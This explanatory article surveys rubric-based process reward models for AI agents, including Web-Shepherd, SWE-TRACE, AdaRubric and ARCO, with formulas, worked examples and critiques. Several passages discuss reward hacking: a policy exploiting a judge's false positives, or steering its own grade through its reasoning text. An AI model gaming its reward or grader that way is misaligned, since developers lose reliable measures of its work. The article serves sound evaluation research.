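# Rubric-based process reward models for AI agents: how step judgements are written and what they can detect

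## What is scored when an agent is judged step by step

A rubric-based process reward model scores the individual steps of an AI agent against written criteria, usually with a second language model as the judge. An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. Developers use the scores to train the agent, to choose among its attempts, or to find where a run went wrong.

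*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a trivia question: "In what year was the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor founded?" The agent can either send a short query to a search tool, which returns one passage of text, or submit a final answer. In one attempt, it immediately submits "1755" as a guess and happens to be right. In another, it searches for Tokarev's university, finds the name in the returned passage, searches for that university's founding year, and then submits "1755".

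A trajectory is the full record of an attempt: the agent's messages, its actions and whatever the environment returned. A step is one message or action together with the context in which the agent took it. The guess therefore has one step, and the careful attempt has three. An outcome reward is a single score for the finished attempt. Here it is 1 if the submitted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so both attempts get a 1. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead, so each search gets its own score, and an answer that no passage supports can score badly even when it is correct.

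A rubric adds the reasons for a judgement by setting out written criteria, each of which the judge decides on separately. For the guessed answer, a rubric might contain "a retrieved passage supports this answer", "the answer is a year" and "the agent had nothing left to look up". The guess meets the criterion about format and fails the other two. A process reward model without a rubric might give the same step 0.3, and a developer would have to work out why. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) ask that criteria be explicit, organised and independent, and that an evaluator be able to check each one separately and reproducibly.

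### Two lines of research

The idea of judging steps came from mathematics. Besides the usual error rate on final answers, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reported a trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems where the model's working contains at least one wrong step. Such solutions are the mathematical counterpart of guessing "1755", and they are much harder to find than solutions with wrong final answers, which a program can easily discard.

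In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had human labellers mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a process reward model to predict the labels. They tested it with Best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to a problem, keeps the one that the scorer ranks highest, and checks its final answer. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition questions, with 100 samples each, the process reward model reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

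The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller reward models trained on identical solutions, which their large reward model labelled in place of humans. Step labels again gave better results. But the model that wrote the solutions was never trained against the step scores, so all of these results are about using a reward model to choose among solutions.

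Rubrics for language models arose from a different problem. Reinforcement learning, which changes a model so that it earns more reward, had worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but there was no such checker for medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) derived a rubric for each query from a reference answer, fixed it before training began, and rewarded whole answers according to a judge's verdicts on the rubric. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical dialogues in HealthBench, a test from the same year, or nearly ten per dialogue.

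Chen and colleagues classify the step labels of 2023 as holistic because each step gets one overall verdict. Rubric-based process reward models combine the step-by-step judgement used in the mathematical work with the list of separately judged criteria used in the work on whole answers.

### From verdicts to a training signal

Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria for step $t$, and the judge gives the step a score $d_{t,j}$ on criterion $j$. Tian and colleagues let each score run from −1 to 1 and take the mean as the step score:

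$$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_{t,j}$$

To take invented numbers, if the guessed "1755" scored −1 for support, +1 for format and −0.6 for leaving the agent's searches unused, its step score would be −0.2.

To rank whole attempts, a system has to combine the step scores of a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ steps into one number $S(\tau)$. The usual candidates are

$$S_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{min}} = \min_t s_t.$$

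*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, gives the sum and the mean as typical ways to combine step scores. Lightman and colleagues tried the minimum and the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, and the product did better. The method determines how an extra step changes an agent's overall score. If three steps score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and the agent adds a redundant search that scores 0.2, the sum rises from 2.1 to 2.3, so the attempt with the wasted search ranks higher. The mean falls from 0.70 to 0.575, and the minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

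Training puts the scores into a loop. The policy, which is the agent model while reinforcement learning is changing it, makes a group of attempts at the same question. A judge or an answer check scores them. The training program then subtracts a baseline, often the group's average, and the result is the advantage: how much better an attempt did than the others. An update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the formula of a widely used version, which also divides by the spread of the group:

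$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group.

Suppose four attempts at the Tokarev question earn outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the two right attempts was the guess, training reinforces guessing as strongly as searching. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce, though one attempt may have found the university and missed only the year. Step scores can give each step its own advantage, which provides a usable training signal in both cases.

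Evidence that this signal makes a better agent is mixed. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome models at picking between attempts, provided the step scores are reliable. Their benefit in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes do better there, and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing the task better. A likely reason is that training gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. In Best-of-N selection, the judge scores N attempts from a policy that need never have trained against it. In training, every false positive (a bad step, or an unmet criterion, that the judge passes as good) earns reward, and the policy can find more of them over many rounds.

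### Five choices every system makes

Human experts may have knowledge that a model lacks, but having them write the criteria is too expensive for most training runs. Most systems therefore use a strong language model or train a model to write them. In some, a model drafts the criteria and people revise them. Errors in the criteria carry through to every later stage. Liu and colleagues point out that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the judge's comments read well.

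Criteria can be written once for a whole dataset, afresh for every action, or at any interval in between. Tian and colleagues argue for writing them afresh for every action. A fixed criterion such as "did the agent search?" separates good from bad attempts early in training, but once the agent has learned to search, it makes other mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person or answering too soon. Fixed criteria do hold every attempt to the same standard, whereas scores from different rubrics may not be comparable. *FaithMed* (2026), which covers medical questions, takes a middle course and selects from prepared groups of criteria according to the kind of step. It uses the group called Acquire to judge a search and the group called Assess to judge a final answer.

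The judge's input also varies between papers. Tian and colleagues give it the question, the earlier steps, the number of searches left and the action itself. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* treats the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response as one unit. In *FaithMed* a step is a thought plus an action. The thought, also called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is the text in which the agent reasons before it acts. Including it shows the judge why the agent made a search, but it also lets the policy influence its own grade through that text.

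Verdicts become numbers in several ways. The plainest is a yes-or-no decision with a weight. *Grad2Reward* (2026) writes the reward for an output $o$ to a query $x$, on a criterion $c$ with weight $w$, as

$$r(x, o \mid c, w) = w \cdot \mathbb{I}[z = \text{True}]$$

where $z$ is the judge's verdict and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 otherwise. Graded scores, like those from −1 to 1 above, keep degrees of quality that a yes or no throws away, but they need a judge that uses the scale consistently. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), on software agents, also uses weights and degrees, yet it applies them once, to the finished trajectory:

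$$s(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, q_k(\tau)$$

with $q_k(\tau)$ between 0 and 1 for how well the whole trajectory satisfies criterion $k$. *SWE-TRACE* calls this a process reward model too. The label fits insofar as the criteria concern how the agent worked, for example whether it inspected the right files before editing. It can rank two failed attempts by how close each came to the fault, but it gives no separate score to any step.

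Finally, the judge can stay frozen during training or change along with the policy. A frozen judge's scores keep the same meaning throughout training, but any weakness it has also goes uncorrected. Tian and colleagues update their judge on the policy's latest attempts so that it can keep up with the policy's new mistakes. A rising average score may then come from a better agent or from a more lenient judge, and telling these apart requires an outside measure, such as the share of correct answers.

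### Why an agent's steps are harder to judge than a proof's

In mathematics, a machine can sometimes settle whether a step is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written solution with a line in Lean, a formal language for proofs, and labels the step according to whether the Lean software accepts the line. These labels can still be disputed. In one case, the mathematics was sound, but the step was labelled an error because the line named a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept. *LeanPRM* also marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench, an expert-labelled test in which a model must find the earliest error, counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. Across three checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags placed before the error marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The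 difference in convention would explain much of that rise, but nobody has audited the early flags to confirm this.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from the outcome. It adds that a process reward model is itself a learned judge and can be gamed as easily as any other learned reward. The paper prefers checks that a program can carry out.

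The word "correct" also covers two properties. Liu and colleagues separate correctness labels, which concern the step by itself, from value labels, which estimate the chance that the attempt will succeed from there. Researchers commonly estimate value by continuing from the same step many times and counting how often the continuation reaches a right answer. A step can be correct but have low value, such as a true statement that doesn't help complete a proof.

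These two properties diverge further when an agent explores. Suppose the agent searches for "Tokarev" and gets a passage about another man of that name. The answer is no closer, but the query was reasonable, and the agent now knows that it needs the first name. Lightman and colleagues labelled steps that are correct but bring no progress "neutral", and in their early data collection some solutions got stuck in endless runs of such steps. An agent that has to find things out should be expected to take some fruitless steps. A judge that penalises all of them encourages the policy to answer too early, while one that excuses all of them lets it add useless steps without penalty. Labellers also can't stop at the first mistake, as they did for most of the mathematical data, because an agent can recover from a bad query with its next one, and the judge should assess whether it does.

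An agent cannot always undo a wrong step the way a mathematician can cross out a wrong line. If it emails the wrong customer or deletes a directory without a backup, a correct final answer does not repair the damage, so the step's score has to reflect harm as well as progress. In AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of judges on web agents, experts reviewed side effects as well as success, according to *AgentProcessBench* (2026). Irreversible actions also make it harder to estimate a step's value by continuing from it many times, because the environment must return to the same state each time. This is easy when the agent searches a fixed set of paragraphs but may be impossible with a live mailbox.

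The judge also depends on facts that only the environment can confirm. A reader can check a line of algebra from the lines above it, but nothing in the guessed answer shows that the university dates from 1755, and a judge without a retrieved passage has only what it memorised in training. Likewise, a judge cannot verify an agent's message that all its tests pass without the output of the test command. Even a judge with the whole history may lack the relevant evidence when it scores a step. Tian and colleagues' judge scores a search from the question, the earlier steps and the query, without the passage that the query returns. A well-aimed query therefore gets the same score whether it returns the answer or an irrelevant passage.

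## Web-Shepherd and SWE-TRACE, which write the criteria once per task

Web-Shepherd, a reward model for web browsing, and SWE-TRACE, a training system for coding agents, both write their criteria when the task arrives and keep them until it ends. This is the simplest way to run a rubric-based process reward model. It needs only one rubric per task, a person can read the rubric before the agent acts, and the same criteria apply to every candidate action. But whoever writes the rubric has to foresee how the task will go, which ARCO avoids by writing new criteria for every action.

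### From an instruction to a checklist

Web-Shepherd (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) scores actions before the agent takes them. The paper explains why with the example of a plane ticket. An agent can't buy eight non-refundable tickets and keep the best one, the way a model can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and submit the best. So the browsing agent proposes several next actions, the reward model scores each one, and only the highest-scoring action is carried out in the browser.

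Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction and the address of the starting page into a checklist of subgoals. It writes a paragraph about what the task will involve, then lists the subgoals with a short description of each. The subgoals are deliberately coarse. For example, setting two filters counts as one subgoal, "filtering", so the order of the clicks doesn't matter. Easy tasks in the training data typically have three or four subgoals, and hard ones have four or five.

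Take an invented instruction: "Book a refundable double room in Lisbon for 12–14 June, under €150 a night." A checklist in Web-Shepherd's style would be:

1. Search for hotels in Lisbon for 12–14 June.
2. Filter the results by free cancellation and price.
3. Select a double room.
4. Complete the booking.

For each proposed action, the model reads the instruction, the checklist, the earlier steps, the agent's thought and the action. It also reads the page as an accessibility tree, a text listing of the page's buttons, links and fields. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then labels each checklist item. "Yes" means the agent is completing the item now or completed it earlier, "In Progress" means partial progress, and "No" covers everything else.

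The reward comes from how probable the model finds each label. For a page $o$, an action $a$ and a checklist of $L$ items, it is

$$r(o,a)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

Web-Shepherd samples five such evaluations and averages them. Suppose the agent has already searched for Lisbon with the right dates, and it now proposes three actions. With invented probabilities, the items might contribute as follows:

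| Checklist item | Click "free cancellation" | Open the first hotel | Scroll down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Filter | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Select a double room | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Complete the booking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Step reward | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The click on "free cancellation" gets 0.50 for the second item because the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the item being in progress. The agent still has to filter by price. That action scores highest, so the browser carries it out.

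All three actions get full credit for the search, which the agent finished earlier, so the reward measures total progress on the task so far. This doesn't matter when the program compares actions on the same page, but it would in reinforcement learning. A policy that received this reward at every step would collect 0.25 for each useless scroll here, and more for each useless scroll near the end of the booking. A developer could instead reward the increase from one step to the next, but Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

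With only three labels and a few items, a single set of written labels often gives several actions the same score. When the larger version of Web-Shepherd scored actions from a single set, it ranked the right action first at every step in only 14.8% of test tasks. Using the probabilities from one evaluation raised this to 48.2%, and averaging over five raised it to 63.7%.

### Training data, results and cost

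To train the model, Kim and colleagues had people write and carry out tasks on 50 real websites, which gave 851 tasks with a full record of what the person did. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task from its instruction and record. It also wrote checklists for further instructions that had no human record, bringing the total to about 3,600 checklists. To get wrong actions, Kim and colleagues sampled alternatives to each human action from several language models and used rules to remove those that were equally good. This left 9,473 accepted and 30,960 rejected actions.

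WebRewardBench, the test introduced with Web-Shepherd, has 776 steps. Each step has one human action and four rejected ones, so guessing is right 20% of the time. On the part that uses WebArena, a set of mock websites for testing agents, the version of Web-Shepherd with 8 billion parameters (8B) picked the human action in 95.7% of steps. GPT-4o picked it in 53.6% with the same checklists and 37.7% without any. A checklist helps an untrained judge a good deal, and training on browsing data helps even more. Web-Shepherd ranked every step correctly in 85% of the WebArena tasks, though the scores imply that there are only 20 of them. On the roughly 200 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of human browsing records, it did so in between 51% and 61%.

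The rejected actions may also have been easy to reject. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of WebArbiter, a later judge that builds on the same human demonstrations. Only 24.19% of its pairs compared two actions of the same type that both targeted elements on the page. In most of the rest, the rejected action named a non-existent element or was the wrong type, such as typing where a click was needed. They did not measure WebRewardBench, but its rejected actions also came from sampling several models, so some of the 95.7% could reflect obvious mistakes.

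Success on live tasks is better evidence because the judge must choose among the actions the agent proposes. Kim and colleagues tested this on WebArena-lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena, with the judge choosing among five candidate actions at each step. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 23.64% with no judge to 34.55% with the 8B Web-Shepherd, or about 18 more tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, it rose from 31.52% to 39.39%.

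An untrained judge could lower an agent's success rate. When GPT-4o-mini used a checklist to pick among GPT-4o's actions, GPT-4o's success fell to 26.67%. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own actions, its success fell to 15.75% without a checklist and was 24.24% with one, roughly where it started. So the checklist mostly undid the damage of using an untrained judge, and the gain came from training the judge. These agents are weak by the standards of 2026, and a stronger agent may make fewer mistakes for such a judge to correct.

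The paper estimates that 1,000 evaluations cost $4.67 with the smaller 3B version of Web-Shepherd, $43.57 with GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 with GPT-4o. The judge's price matters because each evaluation uses about 81,000 input tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The 3B version cost the least, but its gains were smaller than the larger version's, at 8.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 5.5 with GPT-4o. *WebOperator* (2025) later used the same checklists and reward to guide a tree search, in which the agent explores several branches of actions.

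### A rubric for one software bug

*SWE-TRACE* applies the same idea to agents that repair software. The agent receives a bug report, called an issue, and must read the code, edit it and run tests. A separate model first writes a rubric for that issue. Each criterion is a triple $(u_k, z_k, w_k)$ of a rule in plain language, a structured description of the target, and a weight.

There are four types of criteria. Suppose, to invent an issue, that a report tool leaves out the last day of every month. Its rubric might be:

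- **Where to look:** the agent finds the code that selects the dates. Target: the function `in_range` in `filters.py`. Weight 0.35.
- **What to edit:** the agent corrects the comparison with the end date and leaves the function's inputs as they are. Target: `in_range`. Weight 0.35.
- **Disciplined working:** the agent doesn't rerun failing tests without changing anything in between. Target: the test commands. Weight 0.20.
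- **Step budget:** the agent finishes within 40 steps. Target: the step count. Weight 0.10.

The model that applies the rubric learns from pairs of finished attempts at the same issue. In some pairs, one attempt passes the tests and the other fails. In others, both are plausible, but MiniMax 2.5, a large language model, prefers one of them under the rubric. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(\tau^+) - s(\tau^-)\big)$$

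where $\tau^+$ is the preferred attempt, $\tau^-$ is the other, $s$ is the rubric score, and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred attempt's score rises above the other's.

During reinforcement learning, the rubric score $s(\tau)$ joins the outcome reward $r_{\text{exec}}$, which here depends on whether the repair passes all the tests. The paper gives the reward in two cases, which combine into one line:

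$$R(\tau) = \gamma\, r_{\text{exec}}(\tau) + (1-\gamma)\, s(\tau), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \gamma < 1$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.7, a failing attempt earns at most 0.3 and a passing one at least 0.7, so even a high rubric score can't put a failing attempt above a passing one.

This protection disappears when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four failed attempts have rubric scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives them rewards of 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are as large as the advantages that separate success from failure in a mixed group, and changing $\gamma$ would barely change them. On bugs that the policy can't yet fix, the rubric is the only source of training signal, so any mistake in it has its full effect.

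The rubric scores only the finished attempt, so training also reinforces any wasted steps in the best attempt, such as rereading a file unnecessarily.

### Pruning actions at run time

Once training is over, *SWE-TRACE* uses the same scorer to guide individual steps. The agent proposes several actions, and the scorer judges the history so far with each action added to the end. The program then favours the promising ones by sampling from

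$$q(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\beta u(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent itself gives to action $a$, $u(a)$ is the rubric score of the extended history, and $\beta$ sets how much the score counts. If the agent finds two actions equally likely and they score 0.6 and 0.4, then with $\beta = 5$ the program is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the first. It also drops all but the top few, and in the fastest setting it keeps just one.

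The scorer learned from finished attempts and now has to judge unfinished ones. Early in a repair, no candidate has met the editing criterion, so all the scores may be low, but their order can still be useful. The evidence that it is useful is indirect, and comes from success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that Epoch AI, a research institute, has since rated flawed in its September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*. The share of issues solved by the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter models was:

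| Stage | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating shortened demonstrations | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on test results only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Or reinforcement learning with the rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| Rubric-trained agent, several full attempts in parallel | 40.2% | 69.9% |
| Rubric-trained agent, actions pruned by the rubric | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Adding the rubric to reinforcement learning raised the small model's score by 2.7 points and the larger one's by 2.4, and it cut token use by about 10%. Part of the small model's gain reflects the fact that training on test results alone lowered its score. Compared with the small model before reinforcement learning, training with the rubric added only 1.1 points. With 500 issues, the standard error of a score near 63% is about two points. Testing both agents on the same issues makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but gains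 of this size are still uncertain.

Pruning gave the 30B model a further 7.7 points. Running several full attempts in parallel gave it 6.4, so most of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from applying a rubric at each step. Pruning has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 36.5 minutes and 128 executions per issue, compared with 63.8 minutes and 392 executions for the parallel attempts. A single unguided attempt took 22.4 minutes and 70 executions.

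### Failures that a good average hides

Both systems add their criteria scores together, so a strong result on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) tries to prevent this. It gives a language model the task description and asks for five dimensions of quality, each with a weight and a description of every score from 1 to 5. It then reuses the rubric for all tasks of the same type. For a hotel booking, the dimensions are search precision (0.25), form completion (0.25), recovery from errors (0.20), checking the confirmation (0.20) and avoiding redundant actions (0.10). A judge scores every step on every dimension and adds a confidence value for how far the dimension applies to that step.

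Suppose an attempt averages 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning has a weight of 0.3, the overall score is 3.8, and the attempt passes a threshold of 3.5 despite its bad reasoning. AdaRubric's filter also sets a minimum for each dimension, so it rejects the attempt if the minimum for reasoning is 3.

Ding tested the filter by training a 7B model on pairs of better and worse attempts. The resulting agent solved 24.0% of WebArena tasks when the pairs were filtered by overall score, and 27.8% when they were filtered by each dimension, which left fewer pairs. The published averaging formula multiplies each score by its confidence but doesn't divide by the total confidence. If a dimension applies to only one step in eight, its average will be below 1 even when that step earns a 5, and the filter would reject the attempt under the default minimum of 2.5.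 Yet 61.5% of the pairs passed the filter, so either the confidences were rarely low or the program calculated the average in some other way.

The filter can only protect dimensions that are in the rubric. Human experts rated AdaRubric's rubrics 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for expert-written ones. AdaRubric sometimes left out handling CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors) and respecting limits on how often a program may call a service. Ding also reviewed 50 attempts on which AdaRubric and the human raters disagreed. In 28% of them, the agent had broken an unwritten convention of the website, such as its date format, and AdaRubric hadn't marked it down.

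### Harms that nobody listed

Missing criteria matter most when an action does damage. Suppose the agent in the Lisbon booking has found a suitable room and reached the payment page, where the website has already ticked a box for travel insurance. It proposes two actions, "pay now" and "untick the insurance". Paying completes the last item on the checklist, so it scores 1.00. Unticking the box is at best progress towards that item, so it scores no more than 0.875. The program pays, and the user ends up with insurance they didn't ask for.

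A careful judge might mention the insurance in its written feedback, but the reward formula uses only the labels. Web-Shepherd's checklists contain only subgoals to reach, not things to avoid, and no item can contribute less than zero. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that a browsing agent can often undo a bad click with the back button. A checklist of subgoals gives zero both to a harmless wrong click like that and to an action that deletes the user's saved addresses.

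The rubrics in *SWE-TRACE* can include prohibitions, because a criterion about edits may require the agent to preserve something, but someone still has to think of each prohibition beforehand. The reward also limits the effect of such a criterion, since a repair that passes the tests always scores higher than one that fails them. *SWE-TRACE* warns that incomplete tests can accept a repair that breaks the intended behaviour. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, a repair that removes an untested feature still earns at least 0.7, even if the rubric forbids the removal and the judge notices it. A rule like AdaRubric's minimum would let the criterion disqualify the repair, but only if the rule applied to the test result as well as the rubric score.

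### Valid routes that the list leaves out

A fixed list can also penalize good work. Suppose the first hotel in the Lisbon search has a refundable double room for €140. The agent can open it and book the room without using any filters, but the second checklist item then stays at "No" and the finished booking scores about 0.75. The judge would have scored the unnecessary filter click higher, as the table of candidate actions showed.

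Kim and colleagues found mistakes like this when they studied Web-Shepherd's errors. Web-Shepherd often gave scrolling a low score when the next screen would have shown what the agent needed. Other errors came from checklists that included a filter or a customer review section the website didn't have. Those items were probably included because GPT-4o wrote many of the training checklists after being shown how a person completed the task, whereas Web-Shepherd writes its own from the instruction and the address of the starting page.

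Their results also separate the effect of bad lists from that of bad judgements. With reference checklists, the 8B model ranked every step correctly in 61.2% of the Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar domains. With checklists it wrote itself, this dropped to 43.8%. The judge was the same in both cases, so the 17-point drop came from the worse lists. On WebArena the drop was only from 85% to 80%, which is one task in 20. Even with the reference lists, the model misranked at least one step in about four out of ten Mind2Web tasks, and a better list would not fix those errors. For coding agents, RuVerBench directly tests whether judges can verify a written criterion.

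*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival judge, calls checklist-based judging "brittle template matching" that fails when a page's layout or wording changes. That seems too strong for Web-Shepherd, which reads the page and decides in each case whether the agent has achieved a subgoal. A subgoal such as "Select a double room" doesn't depend on where the button is. The criticism applies much better to a checklist item that assumes the site has a particular feature, such as a filter.

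How often a fixed list penalises a valid route is hard to measure, because the tests can also mark valid actions as wrong. WebRewardBench counts the human's action as the right one. Kim and colleagues used rules and their own inspection to remove equally good alternatives, but they concede that the rules can't catch everything. Peng and colleagues built their own pairs of right and wrong actions and had a strong model check 10,000 of them. They discarded a pair only if the model preferred the supposedly wrong action in all five trials, which removed 179 pairs (1.8%). The true share of "wrong" actions in their data that were acceptable is probably higher.

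### Whether SWE-TRACE's rubric contains the answer

Software bugs often have more than one correct fix. In the invented issue about the missing last day, the agent could correct `in_range` or change the code that passes the end date to it. A rubric with `in_range` as the target would score the second fix lower, and training would make that fix less likely relative to other successful repairs. The risk is greater if the rubric's targets come from a known solution.

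*SWE-TRACE* doesn't make clear whether MiniMax 2.5 was given the location of each repair when it wrote rubrics for the training issues. It wrote them from the issue, the code and "available task metadata", and they name the files and functions that the agent should change. The training bugs are synthetic, so the records include where each repair belongs. But the paper says that, when demonstrations were created, only the program that chose the next step used this hidden information. It also says that the rubric generator works "without knowing the answer" at run time, just as in training, but that describes a second model, which learned to imitate MiniMax 2.5's rubrics from the issue, the code and the tests.

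If MiniMax 2.5 was given the location of the repair, the training reward partly measures how closely an attempt resembles the known fix. Developers often train models on known answers, but here the gain of two to three points over test-only training could come from information about where the bug was. A simple bonus for opening the right file might then do as well as a rubric. The method would also be hard to extend to work that has no reference solution. At run time the generator has to predict the targets, and if it picks the wrong file, pruning can discard the correct action before the agent tries it.

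More seriously, the rubric generator may see the tests that SWE-bench uses to grade repairs and hides from the agent. *SWE-TRACE* uses the same symbol, $U$, for the tests that decide whether a repair succeeds and the tests that the generator reads before guiding the agent. If $U$ includes the grading tests, and not only the tests already in the project, the rubric could pass on information about the required fix, and the 71.2% would overstate how well the agent can fix a new bug. The 63.5% is less likely to be inflated this way because that agent worked without pruning.

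## ARCO, which writes new criteria for every action

ARCO writes its criteria after the agent has chosen an action, which avoids the gaps in a fixed checklist. This requires an extra model call at every step, and no person can check the criteria before ARCO uses them to judge the action.

Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on questions that need several facts, like the one about Sergei Tokarev's university. The agent searches a small set of paragraphs supplied with each question, some relevant and some not. It can search up to three times on two of the question sets and up to six times on the third before it must answer.

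### One model that writes and scores

ARCO's judge is a small language model that first writes three short criteria for the current action. It then processes the question, the earlier steps, the action and the new criteria together, and averages its internal representation of all that text. A small added layer turns this average into three scores between −1 and 1, and their mean is the step's reward.

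In one sample, the agent has to find which award a Tunisian-Dutch actor in the film *Collide* won, and it answers "Golden Calf for Best Actor". The criteria are that the answer matches the award asked for, that retrieved evidence supports it, and that it is the best available answer if the agent has no searches left. The judge is instructed to use short phrases rather than explanations, and to treat a malformed action as a wasted turn and a search beyond the limit as a violation.

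All three scores come from the same average, so the first score belongs to the first criterion only because the judge learned that order from examples. Later training never checks this pairing. It uses only the step's mean score, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 have the same effect as three zeros. A −1 beside "retrieved evidence supports it" may therefore not mean that the evidence was the problem.

### Learning from a teacher's annotations

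Before reinforcement learning, both the judge and the policy learn from larger models. GPT-4o-mini attempts each training question several times. GPT-5.4 then reads every complete attempt, writes three criteria for each step and scores them. Tian and colleagues chose the weaker model for the attempts because a near-perfect agent would have made few mistakes for the judge to learn from. The policy imitates only the successful attempts.

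The teacher is given the passage each search returned and whether the final answer was right, which the judge won't have. Its criteria have to fit the information the agent had at the time, but its scores must add up to the outcome reward. A program then corrects the scores if they don't.

This makes the scores hard to interpret as measures of quality. Suppose the teacher initially gives the three steps of a failed attempt −0.2, −0.2 and −0.5. The total has to rise from −0.9 to 0. If the program spreads the correction equally, the labels become 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, so two poor searches now have positive scores. The teacher's instructions describe the scores as shares of credit, not as "standalone quality labels".

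### Many splits fit the same outcome

During reinforcement learning there is no teacher. The judge learns from the outcome of each new attempt by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_\mu = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{B}}\Big(\sum_t s_t - R(\tau)\Big)^2 + \lambda_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of attempts, $s_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $R(\tau)$ is the outcome reward. The first term is the squared gap between the sum of the step scores and the outcome. The second keeps the criteria readable. It grows as the judge's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy saved after the warm-up, and $\lambda_\mu$ sets its weight. Without it, the judge could reduce the first term by writing meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores.

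For an attempt with two searches and a right answer, the scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) both sum to 1, so the first term is zero for both. The outcome therefore can't show whether the searches deserve half the credit or none.

More data may not settle the matter either. Suppose another attempt makes the same two searches but gives a wrong answer. Its scores must sum to 0, and both (0.2, 0.3, −0.5) and (0, 0, 0) do. The judge is given the whole history when it scores the final answer, so in principle it can choose a final score that balances whatever it gave the searches.

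In practice, the starting point narrows the choice a good deal. If a successful attempt has scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, their sum is 0.2 below the target of 1, and the gradient of the squared gap is the same for all three. Training therefore pushes each score up equally, regardless of what the step did, which tends to preserve the differences learned from the teacher. But the same network scores every attempt, so if repeated searches occur mostly in failures, most of the pushes on their scores are downward, and the judge can learn to score them lower. Because it learns this by association, it could also lower the score of a sensible search that agents tend to make on hard questions.

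*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) analyses a related loss that has a single best solution. In its simplest form, the loss multiplies the score of one randomly chosen step by the number of steps and compares the result with the attempt's total reward. The best score for a step is then the average, over the attempts that contain it, of the total reward divided by the number of steps. With three-step attempts, a search that appears in two successes and one failure gets (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.22. This removes the ambiguity by sharing credit equally among the steps of each attempt, whether or not they contributed to the result.

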